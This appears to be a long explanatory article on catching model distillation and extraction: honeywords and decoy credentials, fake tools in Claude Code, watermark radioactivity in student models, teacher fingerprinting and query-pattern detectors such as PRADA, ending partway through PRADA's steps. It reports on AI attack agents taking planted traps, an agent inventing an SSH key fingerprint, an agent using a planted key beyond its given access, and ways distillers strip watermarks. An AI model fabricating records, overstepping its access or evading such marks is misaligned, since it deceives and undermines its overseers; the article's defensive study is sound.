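A thief who has cracked all 20 hashes but can't tell which password is real has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it. The other 19 passwords set off the alarm, so the system catches 95% of such thieves who try to log in. Juels and Rivest call a method ε-flat if the thief's best possible strategy finds the real password with probability ε. The chance of catching a thief who tries to log in is at least 1 − ε. With 20 candidates, ε can't be lower than 1/20, because a random guess succeeds that often.

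The chance of catching a thief falls quickly when the fakes are easy to tell from the real password. One way to make honeywords is to replace the last few characters of the real password at random. If the candidates are "57\*flavors", "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz", the real one is obvious. If a thief can narrow the list to *m* equally plausible candidates, including the real password, the chance of catching them is (*m* − 1)/*m*.

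| Candidates that still look plausible | Chance of catching the thief |
|---|---|
| 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 0% |

Fakes also have to match the statistics of real passwords as well as their appearance, or a thief may still be able to pick out the real one. Juels and Rivest cite research in which people who put a single digit in their password chose 1 about half the time. Suppose a system makes nine honeywords by replacing that digit with each of the other nine. A thief who always picks the version with the 1 is right about half the time, so the detection rate is about 50% instead of the 90% expected from ten candidates.

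Juels and Rivest solve this by choosing part of the real password at random. The user proposes a password, and the system gives them three random digits to add. The fakes have the same beginning but different random digits, so nothing in the list shows which one is real. Random canaries give strong evidence for the same reason.

A lower detection rate can still be useful if the thief attacks many accounts. With a 25% chance of detection per account, a thief who attacks ten accounts has about a 94% chance of setting off at least one alarm, provided the chances are independent.

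Honeywords can also cause false alarms. If a honeyword differs from the real password by a digit or two, the user can type it by accident. Juels and Rivest suggest three-digit endings that differ by multiples of 13, because mistyping one digit or swapping two neighbouring digits never changes a number by a multiple of 13. Someone who knows a user's real password could also guess a honeyword and enter it on purpose, to make the site lock accounts or force everyone to change their passwords. Juels and Rivest's recommended design ignores the honeywords that are easiest to guess from the real password, which lowers the detection rate to 90% in their example.

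A provider that plants fake credentials in training data has one advantage, which is that it can try to remove all the real ones. If it succeeds, any credential that an attacker extracts and tries will be fake. But someone who extracts training data may have no use for credentials and may never try the decoys, unlike a password thief, who has to log in to gain anything.

### Google's invented search results

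In 2010 Google suspected that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was learning from its outputs. According to InternetNews' *Google-Microsoft Search Cheat Charges Heat Up*, Google noticed in late October that its top result was appearing more often at the top of Bing. This was weak evidence, since two good search engines should often agree.

In December, Google's engineers made up about 100 queries that nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag". The queries produced few or no results on Google or Bing. According to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, the engineers wrote temporary code to put an irrelevant page at the top of Google's results for each one. Twenty engineers then installed Internet Explorer 8 with the Bing toolbar, searched for the queries and clicked on the planted results. NDTV reported that Bing began returning the planted pages for seven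 to nine of the 100 queries, and that the first ones appeared within a couple of weeks. Amit Singhal of Google compared the queries to marked bills in a bank.

Microsoft denied copying. It said Bing learned from the clicks of Internet Explorer users who had agreed to share their data, and that these clicks were one of more than 1,000 signals in its ranking. Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft called the experiment a "honeypot" ploy to make Bing look as if it had cheated.

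Both accounts can be true. The planted results show that information travelled from Google's results pages through users' browsers into Bing, but they don't show how much it affected ordinary searches. A search engine has almost no other signals for a nonsense word, so even a weak one can decide the ranking. A planted item is good evidence of contact with the source, but it doesn't reliably show how much someone copied.

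Google needed many decoys because each one was unlikely to reach Bing. If each had an independent 8% chance, ten decoys would have had a 43% chance of producing no hits. With 100, that chance would have been about 1 in 4,000.

Google suspected a particular channel, the browser and its toolbar, and its engineers could feed the decoys into it. An AI provider usually lacks that advantage, because someone who distils a model writes their own prompts and would not ask about "hiybbprqag". If the provider plants false answers to questions people are more likely to ask, its paying customers will receive them too.

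### Four places to plant a decoy

A honey record in training data must meet the same conditions as a canary string to be effective, and the attacker must also use it. With 100 canaries among 100,000 recoverable items, an attacker who recovers 1,000 items has about a 63% chance of setting off the alarm. If the 100 items are fake credentials and the attacker tries only one in five of those they find, the chance falls to about 18%. It returns to 63% if the attacker automatically tests every credential, and an attacker who looks specifically for credentials should find the planted ones sooner.

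A decoy in a document store stays there word for word, so the model doesn't have to memorise it. Many companies connect a model to their own files, and software searches the files for passages related to each question and adds them to the model's input. The company could plant a fake document and raise an alarm whenever the search returns it, but the search looks for similar meaning, so an employee's innocent question about pay may bring up a fake file about salaries. An alarm that goes off when someone tries a fake password from the document should be more reliable.

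In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) describe a system that wastes an attacker's queries by steering them towards a network of decoy facts that have little value for training a copy of the model. They report that it preserves performance for ordinary users in medical and financial tests. The system is mainly a form of prevention, since it can work without alerting anyone to the attack.

A developer can also put a decoy in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. Users often try to make models recite it. A fake key or internal web address in the prompt needs no training, and the developer can replace it at any time. The developer can also give each customer a different decoy, so its use would show whose conversation leaked. An alarm triggered by that use would indicate that someone obtained the prompt, but not whether they extracted training data or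 weights. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* points out that a scan of the model's output can miss a credential released one character at a time over several turns, but an alarm on the credential's use would still work.

Decoys can also go among the tool definitions, where an agent reads what each tool does and what input it takes. Rassul and Rashid used such decoys to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. They combined three fake tools, five fake credentials and a list of approved values, such as the bank accounts the agent could send money to. Their system raised an alarm for 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

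The decoys account for only some of the detections. On GPT-4o-mini, the fake tools went off 15 times and the list of approved values 120 times, while the fake credentials never went off in the standard tests. Rassul and Rashid report no false alarms in 485 normal runs and put the upper limit on the true false-alarm rate at 0.79%. But those runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each, and if repeats of the same task tend to turn out alike, the limit is closer to 4%.

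### The fake tools in Claude Code

Anthropic appears to have built decoy tools as a defence against distillation. On March 30, 2026, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the leak contained more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed human error in packaging the release, and said that no customer data was exposed.

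alex000kim, a programmer who went through the code the next day, found a setting called `ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC`. When it is on, Claude Code adds a field to its requests that asks Anthropic's server to insert fake tool definitions into the system prompt. The code sends this field only if the user runs the command-line version, connects directly to Anthropic and has a feature that Anthropic can switch on remotely. On alex000kim's reading, the purpose is to spoil the data of anyone who records Claude Code's traffic to train a competing model.

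The code also contains a second measure, which replaces the text Claude writes between tool calls with a summary, so someone recording the traffic would not capture the full reasoning. This measure was active only for Anthropic staff.

The fake tools are on the server, so the leak doesn't reveal their names, how many there are, or whether Anthropic ever used them on customers. It also doesn't show how they would end up in a competitor's training data. The server adds the definitions after the request leaves the user's computer, so a recording made on that computer would not contain them. They would have to appear in Claude's answers, for example if Claude tried to call one of the tools.

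The code also doesn't show that Anthropic uses the fake tools for detection. They could be used that way, because a competitor's model that tried to call a tool found only in Anthropic's decoys would suggest that it had been trained on data containing them. alex000kim thought that a serious distiller could find ways around both measures after about an hour with the source code, partly because the user's own software has to request the decoys. He concluded that the real protection is probably legal.

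### Innocent users, false facts and invented records

A model may show a fake credential to someone who never asked for one. For example, a programmer requests a sample configuration file, and the model fills in a fake key it has memorised. If the programmer runs the file unchanged, the alarm goes off although nobody tried to extract anything. The provider can look for the conversation in which the model produced the key, but if the key was used months later from an unfamiliar address, it may be hard to tell this user from an attacker. Testing the model on ordinary programming requests before release would show how often it produces the key.

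AI agents make innocent use of decoys more likely. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a legitimate agent the correct key to a database of fake records and left a planted key on a debugging page. The agent found the planted key, used it instead of its own and lost its access. This happened in a single run with a small model, but it contradicts the assumption that only attackers touch decoys. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as blocking the client for 15 minutes.

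Decoys can also slow down agents that do nothing wrong. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) added fake solutions, misleading hints and decoy pages to hacking puzzles. Some agents followed the decoys to a wrong answer, and those that still found the right one typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more tokens of reasoning.

A false fact in the training data causes a different kind of harm. If a provider invents a side effect of a real drug, a patient may read about it. Inventing the drug as well is safer, because people have little reason to ask about it. Distillers also have little reason to ask, so the safest false facts are the least likely to reach a copied model.

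Models also invent records. *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), from the security company Thinkst, describes a decoy that requested the fingerprint of an agent's SSH key, which identifies a computer, and the agent made one up. Models can invent people too, and an invented person may share a name with a honey record. Suppose a service writes a million fictional names a day, drawn evenly from 1,000 first names and 10,000 surnames. If the provider has planted 100 such names, it should expect about ten accidental matches a day. The record therefore needs a part that nobody could produce by chance, such as a long random customer number, and the alarm should depend on that part.

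An attacker's model can also copy a honey record slightly wrong. If it changes one character of a fake key, the attempt looks like an ordinary failed login and triggers no alarm unless the system also checks for near matches. In one of Ghifiardi's test sessions, an agent read the page with the planted key and then presented a credential that the system didn't recognise, so the trap didn't detect the attempt.

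### Decoys against human intruders

Much of the evidence that decoys work comes from intrusions into ordinary computer networks. *Rouxii* (2026) summarises the Tularosa study, in which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had 130 professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them, try to break into a network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that it might. Participants who were told that deception was possible made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. A defender may therefore benefit from announcing that decoys exist, as long as nobody learns which items they are.

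Planted credentials have also exposed real intruders. In April 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in an automated GitHub workflow at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, and extracted credentials from it. One of them was a decoy, and its use alerted the company's security team. Such cases can't provide a detection rate, because a company that relies on decoys may never learn about intruders who never triggered them.

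### Do AI intruders take the bait?

AI agents now carry out break-ins too, and researchers have begun to test whether decoys catch them. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a questionnaire study by the security company Horizon3.ai, showed 21 models material that an attacker might find while exploring a system, such as lists of files and web requests, and asked what they would attack. The models chose the planted traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human red-teamers in an earlier study.

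Recognising a trap did little to help the models avoid it. When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked that trap 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 98% of the traps and attacked 73%. However, marking a line in a questionnaire has no consequences, while a real attacker who touches a decoy may lose access. Horizon3.ai also sells security services, so tests in which agents carry out actual attacks are more informative.

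In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on web applications with known flaws. Before each attack, a model read the application's source code, planned fake pages and credentials, and predicted where an attacker would strike. A program watched incoming requests, and as soon as a visitor used a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point, it sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a hacking framework that criminals and spies had used earlier in 2026. The table shows how many of the real applications they broke into.

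| Attacker and tasks | No defence | With decoys and rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The reduction is large, although nine of the 40 defended tasks in the second row had no valid run and each task had only one run per setting. But the reduction doesn't measure the effect of the decoys alone. In the second row's 31 valid runs, an attack on a predicted weak point identified ARTEX 17 times, and decoys identified it 14 times. Roh and colleagues didn't test a system that used the same warning signs to block visitors without decoys, so how much the deception added is unknown.

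The two attackers also differed in how often they reported planted secrets as genuine. ARTEX did so in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of these it labelled some other item a decoy in its report. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, although it had attacked most of the traps in the questionnaire. Submitting a secret is a stricter test than touching a trap, and Roh and colleagues had told both attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts. Still, the questionnaire would poorly predict how often a capable agent acts on a fake credential.

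The false alarm test was encouraging but narrow. A program that followed links like an ordinary visitor never triggered the rerouting in 117 runs, but it didn't log in, search or upload files, which real users do.

Whether an agent takes a decoy depends heavily on where the decoy is placed. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, a debugging page leaked a real key, and the decoys were elsewhere in the system. The agent took the real key, exported the records in six requests and never looked at a decoy. Ghifiardi then tested another small model in 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions. With the leak in place, the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi removed the leak, the agent failed in all 20. When a planted key replaced the real one on the same page, the agent also failed in all 20, and the system identified and blocked it in 19.

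All the measurable prevention therefore came from removing the real key, and the decoy added a way to detect attempts. Because there were only 20 sessions, the true detection rate for this setup could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. The model also had information about which pages to visit, which made it more likely to find the decoy.

Thinkst's new decoy is a web server that offers to help visiting agents and asks them about their plans. Thinkst, which sells decoys, reports that agents fell for it 100% of the time on its internal test networks, but doesn't say how many attempts this figure covers or give a false alarm rate.

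Agents could also become harder to fool. Roh and colleagues report that *Rouxii* found agents can be good at spotting decoy systems when suitably prompted. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that some attack agents already skip computers they suspect are decoys.

### Carrying decoys over to models

An intruder has to explore a network after breaking in, so the defender can put decoys where the intruder will look. An attacker who searches a model's training data for credentials is in a similar position. Ghifiardi's results suggest that the provider should remove the real credentials and put fake ones where that attacker would expect to find them. The defender benefits even more if an agent does the extraction and tests every key it finds.

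A honey record is no better than a canary against someone who only wants the text of a novel, because a fake password elsewhere in the training data is as easy to ignore as the decoys in Ghifiardi's first experiment.

It is also harder to identify who triggered a decoy in training data. A network decoy reveals which client touched it, and Ghifiardi's system could block that client while others kept working. Every user of a model draws on the same training data, so a login with a planted key shows that the record leaked, but not through which account. The provider can search its stored answers for the key, but this fails if the model wrote it in a disguised form, if the provider has deleted the conversation, or if the attacker ran stolen weights. Decoys in system prompts and document stores can differ between customers, which makes leaks easier to trace.

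Distillation is the hardest case for a honey record. The distiller wants the model's answers to train a student model and may never read them, let alone try a password that appears in one. A decoy can then reveal the copying only if the student model learns it and an outsider can find it there, as Google found its decoy seating chart on Bing.

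## Marks that show up in a copied model

An AI provider controls every answer a distiller receives, so it can put a hidden pattern, or mark, into those answers and later test a rival model for that pattern.

The provider can check a suspect model for these marks without tracing the accounts that collected the answers, but it must be able to query that model. Anthropic, by contrast, relied on account data to link about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI companies.

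Watermarks are more familiar as a way to tell whether an AI model wrote a given passage. The test described here instead checks whether a model learned from marked passages. The trace in a student model is much weaker than the mark in the teacher's own text, so running an ordinary text detector on a few of the student's answers will usually find nothing.

### Wrong answers to a secret set of queries

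The simplest mark is a wrong answer. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) uses this mark to protect classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into fixed categories. Software between the customer and the model changes the answers to fewer than 0.5% of queries. Someone who trains a copy on the answers also trains it on these errors.

For each query, the software computes a keyed hash, a number that looks random but that anyone with the secret key can recompute. It reads the first 128 bits as a number between 0 and 2¹²⁸, and changes the answer only if that number falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5% of the range, about one query in 200 gets a wrong answer. The other 128 bits determine which wrong category the customer gets. The same query always produces the same hash, so a copier can't expose the wrong answers by repeating a query or sending it from a second account.

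To test a suspect model, a judge sends it the queries that received planted wrong answers and counts how many of those answers it repeats. Suppose a customer sent 100,000 images and got 500 wrong labels. Even if an independent model gave the planted label one time in ten, it would match only about 50. A suspect that matches 300 was almost certainly trained on those answers. Because the 500 images came from one customer's queries, the result also points to the account that supplied the training data.

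Szyller and colleagues report that DAWN marked every copy made with two leading extraction attacks of the time. The owner could demonstrate the copying with confidence above 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴, and the service's accuracy fell by 0.03% to 0.5%. *DynaMarks* (2022) points out that DAWN doesn't protect against an attacker who sends several nearly identical images when only one of them gets a false label.

Honest customers also receive the wrong answers. One extra mistake in 200 may not matter much in a service that sorts holiday photos, but a provider that deliberately returned a wrong drug dose that often would be hard to defend.

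An owner can also build a mark into the original classifier by training it to give a chosen wrong answer to certain unusual inputs. This behaviour carries over when someone copies the weight files, but not when they train a new model on the classifier's answers to ordinary inputs, because the unusual inputs never come up. To fix this, *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) trains the classifier to use the same internal features for the unusual inputs and its real task. A copy that learns the task then tends to learn the mark too, and removing the mark should make the copy worse at the task.

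### A trace in the choice of words

Language models allow a less harmful mark because many sentences can continue equally well with any of several words. A provider can hide a pattern in these word choices without making the model's answers false.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such a pattern survives in a student model. In the main experiments, the watermarking software combines the two preceding tokens with a secret key to select a random quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list. It raises the scores of the green tokens before the model picks the next one, then draws a new list for the following token. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. In 100 tokens of unmarked text, about 25 should be green, and the chance of finding 50 or more is about 7 in 100 million.

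A student trained on marked text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens, which Sander and colleagues call radioactivity. To detect it, they collect a large amount of the student's text and count the green tokens, *S*, among the *N* tokens they score. If the student never trained on marked text, *S* follows a binomial distribution, as if each token had an independent chance γ of being green, here 0.25. For large samples, the distance from the expected count in standard deviations is

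z = (S − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

The p-value is the chance that a student with no marked training data would produce at least *S* green tokens. For example, a suspect model might pick a green token 25.3% of the time instead of the expected 25%.

| Tokens scored | Green by chance | Green found | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,530 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 25,300 | 2.2 | 0.014 |
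| 600,000 | 150,000 | 151,800 | 5.4 | 0.00000004 |

The same tiny preference means nothing in 10,000 tokens and is very strong evidence in 600,000.

With samples this large, small counting errors can also produce false alarms. The provider gets the best signal by prompting the suspect with text like the distiller's training data, but that text may carry the mark. If the suspect repeats a phrase from the prompt, the green tokens in that phrase come from the provider. Sander and colleagues therefore score each sequence of tokens only once and skip sequences that could have come from the prompt. Without the prompt rule, a model with no marked training data got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have led to a false accusation. With the rule, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from an innocent model.

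### How much marked text and how many queries

For their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, then fine-tuned Llama 1 on them. They varied the share of marked pairs from 0 to 100%. The table shows the smallest share they report detecting with a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

| What the provider has | Marked share of the student's fine-tuning data |
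|---|---|
| Student's weights and a record of the answers the distiller received | 1% |
| Student's answers and a record of the answers the distiller received | 1% |
| Student's weights only | 5% |
| Student's answers only | 10% |

The smallest share Sander and colleagues tried was one per cent, so the true minimum in the first two rows may be lower. The provider has the record only if it knows which accounts the distiller used, so the last two rows are more realistic. With the student's weights, the provider can feed its own marked text through the student and read the prediction at every position. Without them, it has to generate text from the student. Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens, which they estimated at around 10,000 queries, a number an ordinary customer could send.

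The mark is easier to detect in the student when the green list depends on fewer preceding tokens, called the window. In a separate test with only marked training data and 30,000 scored tokens, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and 0.04 for four. Shorter token sequences recur more often in the training data, so the student has more chances to learn which tokens follow them.

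The provider also has to test the kind of text the student was trained on. When a student was trained on marked English, tests in English found overwhelming evidence of the mark, but p-values in four other languages ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². A provider that doesn't know what the distiller collected can run several tests and combine their p-values.

### Fingerprints designed for distillation

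The green list was invented to label text, and its designers did not choose it for how well a student would learn it. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, change which green tokens get a boost. They use a small stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy, and adjust the score of each token by

q × (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q × L if it is not

where *q* is the probability the proxy gives the token and *L* is the total probability it gives all the green tokens. If *L* is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets almost nothing. The ordinary rule raises both by the same amount, which sometimes pushes the teacher towards an odd word that the student would hardly learn to use anyway.

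Xu and colleagues compared the two rules at the same teacher accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Their rule gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary one 0.09. Even 0.01 would be thin evidence for an accusation. Stronger settings give lower p-values but worse answers. The researchers expect that providers won't accept worse answers for ordinary customers and will mark only the traffic they already suspect. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the evidence weakened as the marked share fell.

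If a fraction *g* of *n* sampled tokens is green, the p-value used by Xu and colleagues is at most exp(−2*n*(*g* − γ)²), where γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. They set γ to one half, so a student that picks green tokens 52% of the time over 10,000 samples gets a p-value of at most about 0.0003.

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) test for the same watermark by comparing the gradients of whole answers instead of counting tokens. Counting tokens works only where the student reuses windows that were common in the teacher's answers. A gradient lists the small changes to a model's weights that would make the model more likely to produce a given text. Because the student's weights are not available, they compute every gradient on a separate small model, the probe.

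The researchers send the suspect model 1,900 questions and average the gradients its answers produce in the probe. The teacher then answers 512 other questions under the real key and under each of 999 decoy keys that never marked any customer's text, which gives one average gradient per key. Answers to mathematics problems all push the probe in similar directions, so the researchers measure these shared directions on 43 models without the watermark and remove them from the gradients. They then rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's. As in the random-canary test, the real key has a 0.1% chance of ranking first if the suspect never learned from text marked with it.

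Chang and colleagues started from 24 different models and trained about 1,200 students for each window size on marked solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows detection rates based only on the students' answers, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Window size | Gradient test | Token counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1% |

Chang and colleagues argue that the gradient test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, and that evading it therefore means giving up the capability the distiller wanted. Their results don't fully support this. Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of GSM8K problems, yet the test caught only 24% of these students at the largest window. Token counting also did far better than the gradient test on students built on Gemma-2-2B, catching 88% of them at the smallest window compared with 7%.

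The gradient test also needs a lot of marked data. At the largest window and a false positive rate of 1%, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried the mark, and its detection rate passed 90% only when three-quarters did. Sander and colleagues needed only 10%, but that was 10,000 examples in their data and 190 here, so the absolute amount of marked text may matter as well as the share. They also used a smaller window.

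Chang and colleagues confirmed that the provider has to guess which skill the distiller wanted to copy. When they tested the same mathematics student models with new questions from the collection used for training, they detected 83% at the largest window and a 1% false positive rate. They detected only 10% with GSM8K questions and 4% with programming questions. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that the owner can write suitable queries, because distillation mainly transfers behaviour on particular tasks. This is reasonable when a rival advertises the skill it copied, but a negative result in one subject doesn't rule out copying in others.

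### Marks already in use

Some commercial models now carry watermarks, although their providers introduced them for a different reason. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for Claude models on its API, in its own products and on three cloud platforms. The company adopted them to comply with the European Union's AI Act and uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method also used in Gemini.

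Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A language model normally uses a random number to pick among plausible words, and the watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and a few preceding words. Anthropic found no effect on quality in internal tests, which largely answers the objection that marks make answers worse, an objection that does apply to the green list and to deliberate errors. But the watermark can act only where the model has a real choice of words, so code and factual passages carry less of it. A provider that mainly wants to protect its model's programming ability would have a weaker mark to look for.

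Anthropic doesn't mention distillation in either description, and a student model might not inherit this watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that SynthID-Text left a very strong trace in students when it used zero or one preceding tokens, but none they could detect when it used two or three. Chang and colleagues' gradient test detected it at larger windows of preceding tokens, in 78% of students at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Anthropic has not said how many preceding tokens its version uses.

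Claude's watermark also contains nothing that identifies a user or organisation. If a rival model had inherited it, the mark would point to Claude but not to the account that collected the answers. DAWN's wrong labels would also identify the account.

### Removing the mark or mixing teachers

A distiller who suspects a watermark can have another model paraphrase the answers before training on them. Pan and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrasing weakened the inherited mark but did not fully remove a strong one. It also lowered the student models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, by 15 to 32%. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which puts watermarks into written-out reasoning, reports that filtering or paraphrasing strong enough to hide the mark also destroyed the reasoning that made the data worth copying.

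Distillers can sometimes remove the watermark with less damage to the student. Pan and colleagues also tested a method that estimates the watermark's rules from the student and cancels them as the student generates text, which removed the mark and kept nearly all of the student's ability. The method works because the choice of a marked word depends on only a few preceding tokens, while knowledge depends on much more of the text. The provider therefore faces a tradeoff, since watermarks that depend on fewer preceding tokens pass more reliably into a student but have rules that are easier to work out.

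Further training on unmarked data can hide the trace too. When Chang and colleagues trained their students on general reasoning examples, the gradient test fell to 1% detection at a 1% false positive rate, which is chance level, even at the smallest window. The mark was still in the weights, and a test with access to them detected 82% of the students. However, that test used the distiller's own training examples, which a provider would have only if it had identified the right accounts in its logs. By contrast, mild compression lowered the gradient test's detection rate by at most three percentage points, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, left most students detectable.

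Some distillers may weaken the mark without trying to. If they collect answers from several providers, each provider's mark appears in a smaller share of the training data, and the marks can interfere with one another. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a student of two teachers with different watermarking methods still showed both marks, but much more faintly. Adding more teachers while keeping the total data constant made the marks harder to detect but left the student's performance about the same.

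### Marks that arrive by accident

As with a canary, finding a mark doesn't show how the developer got the marked text. Anthropic notes that its watermark stays in a passage that someone copies elsewhere, and that Claude's translation of a person's writing also carries the mark. A developer who collects web pages will pick up such passages without querying Claude. Sander and colleagues give the example of crowd workers who used ChatGPT for tasks they were supposed to do themselves, so a company paying for human-written data received a model's text.

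Sander and colleagues could detect the mark without a record of the distiller's answers only when at least 5–10% of the fine-tuning data carried it, so scattered passages may be too few to matter. But they measured this on one small dataset, and none of these experiments trained a model from scratch on web text in which a small share carries a popular provider's watermark. Even a small share of trillions of tokens is a lot of text, and the amount will probably grow because about 190 organisations have signed the European code of practice that covers such marks.

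A developer can also train on a large amount of a teacher model's output without intending to copy the teacher. Researchers have built whole instruction datasets from the answers of commercial models, and other developers have trained on those datasets. Every test described here could flag a model fine-tuned on such a dataset, even if its developer never had an account with the teacher's owner.

A provider could narrow down the source of a copied model's training data by using a separate watermark key for accounts it already suspects. Text generated for other users would carry a different mark, so finding the suspected accounts' mark in a rival model would connect the model to those accounts, although the answers could still have been leaked or resold. DAWN offers a similar link, because the wrong answers it gives each customer are specific to that customer's queries.

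### Identifying the teacher without a mark

Many models were deployed before their providers added watermarks, so researchers have looked for other traces that a teacher model leaves in a student model trained on its outputs. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's summaries and answers. Shared phrases were unreliable clues, but patterns in the order of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns, worked better because students imitated the patterns their teachers preferred.

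*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the probabilities that the student and a reference model assign to each candidate teacher's answers, much as the GPT-2 study did to find memorised text. The experiments used 24 students, made from four base models, three teachers and two sets of prompts. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) also scores each candidate against the student and picks the one with the highest score. It uses test inputs on which the student is confident, because these tend to distinguish the true teacher from the others.

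These methods pick the best match from a list, so they always produce a name, even if the real teacher isn't on the list or the model had no teacher. With three candidates, a random guess is right a third of the time. To accuse a rival, a provider would also need to know how high an independent model can score, and it has no decoy keys with which to measure that. Two developers who trained on similar web text might produce similar models without either copying the other.

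### When a model gives another company's name

A model introducing itself as a competitor's product is some evidence of distillation, though people often treat it as proof. A teacher model's answers may include statements such as "I was developed by OpenAI", and a student model trained on those answers can learn to repeat them. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses these false statements as one measure of how heavily a model was distilled from others.

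*Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some models giving different answers to different prompts. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Distillation from the leading companies' models would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary web text, which contains many published conversations with their chatbots. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) records cases that distillation explains poorly. GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3, its predecessor. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. iFlytek, a Chinese company whose Spark model raised similar suspicions, blamed a common dataset that included references to OpenAI. In *Just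 Ask*, Baidu's model named "OpenCore AI" as its developer.

A prompt can also cause a model to misidentify itself. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* excludes conversations in which DeepSeek-V3, playing a character called ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had developed it. A screenshot of one answer may not show the instructions that came before it.

A model that names its developer correctly may still be a copy. *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) points out that someone who has copied a model can instruct it how to answer questions about its origin. A wrong name may justify a closer look, but it can't be used to estimate the false positive rate, which is the share of uncopied models that also give a wrong name. Measuring that rate would require a collection of models that had never trained on another model's text, and few recent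 models are likely to qualify.

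## Detecting extraction from the pattern of queries

A provider can look for marks in a copy only after someone has built it. Queries arrive during the attack, so a detector that monitors them could let the provider stop the attack partway.

A single query rarely reveals an attacker. People who copy language models often send sentences from Wikipedia, questions from a published reading test or questions about medicine, and an ordinary customer could send any of these. But copying a model takes thousands of answers, and someone who chooses thousands of queries to cover a subject will usually send a different mixture than customers do. A query-pattern detector tests a whole window of traffic for that difference.

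Published false alarm rates vary widely. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested a detector on text from academic datasets. The detector flagged 0.3% of windows of innocent traffic and every window of pure attack traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports the same kind of test on real chat traffic, where the false alarm rate was 11.6% with a threshold meant to allow only 1%.

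### PRADA and the distances between queries

Early detectors of this kind protected decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of tests on the input. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector intended to work for neural networks too, and tests it on image classifiers. It is designed to catch attackers who have few real images and make more by altering them. Such an attacker might start with ten photographs per category, train a rough copy on the model's answers, and shift the pixels of each image by a fixed step in a direction calculated from the copy. The altered images lie at unusually regular distances from the originals.

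PRADA examines each customer separately:

1. The model classifies a new image as usual.
2. PRADA finds the most similar earlier image that the same customer sent and the model put in the same category. It measures the distance between the two, which for images is the ordinary straight-line distance computed over all pixel values.
3. It adds this distance to a list. It keeps the image for later comparisons only if the distance is large enough, which saves it from storing near-duplicates.
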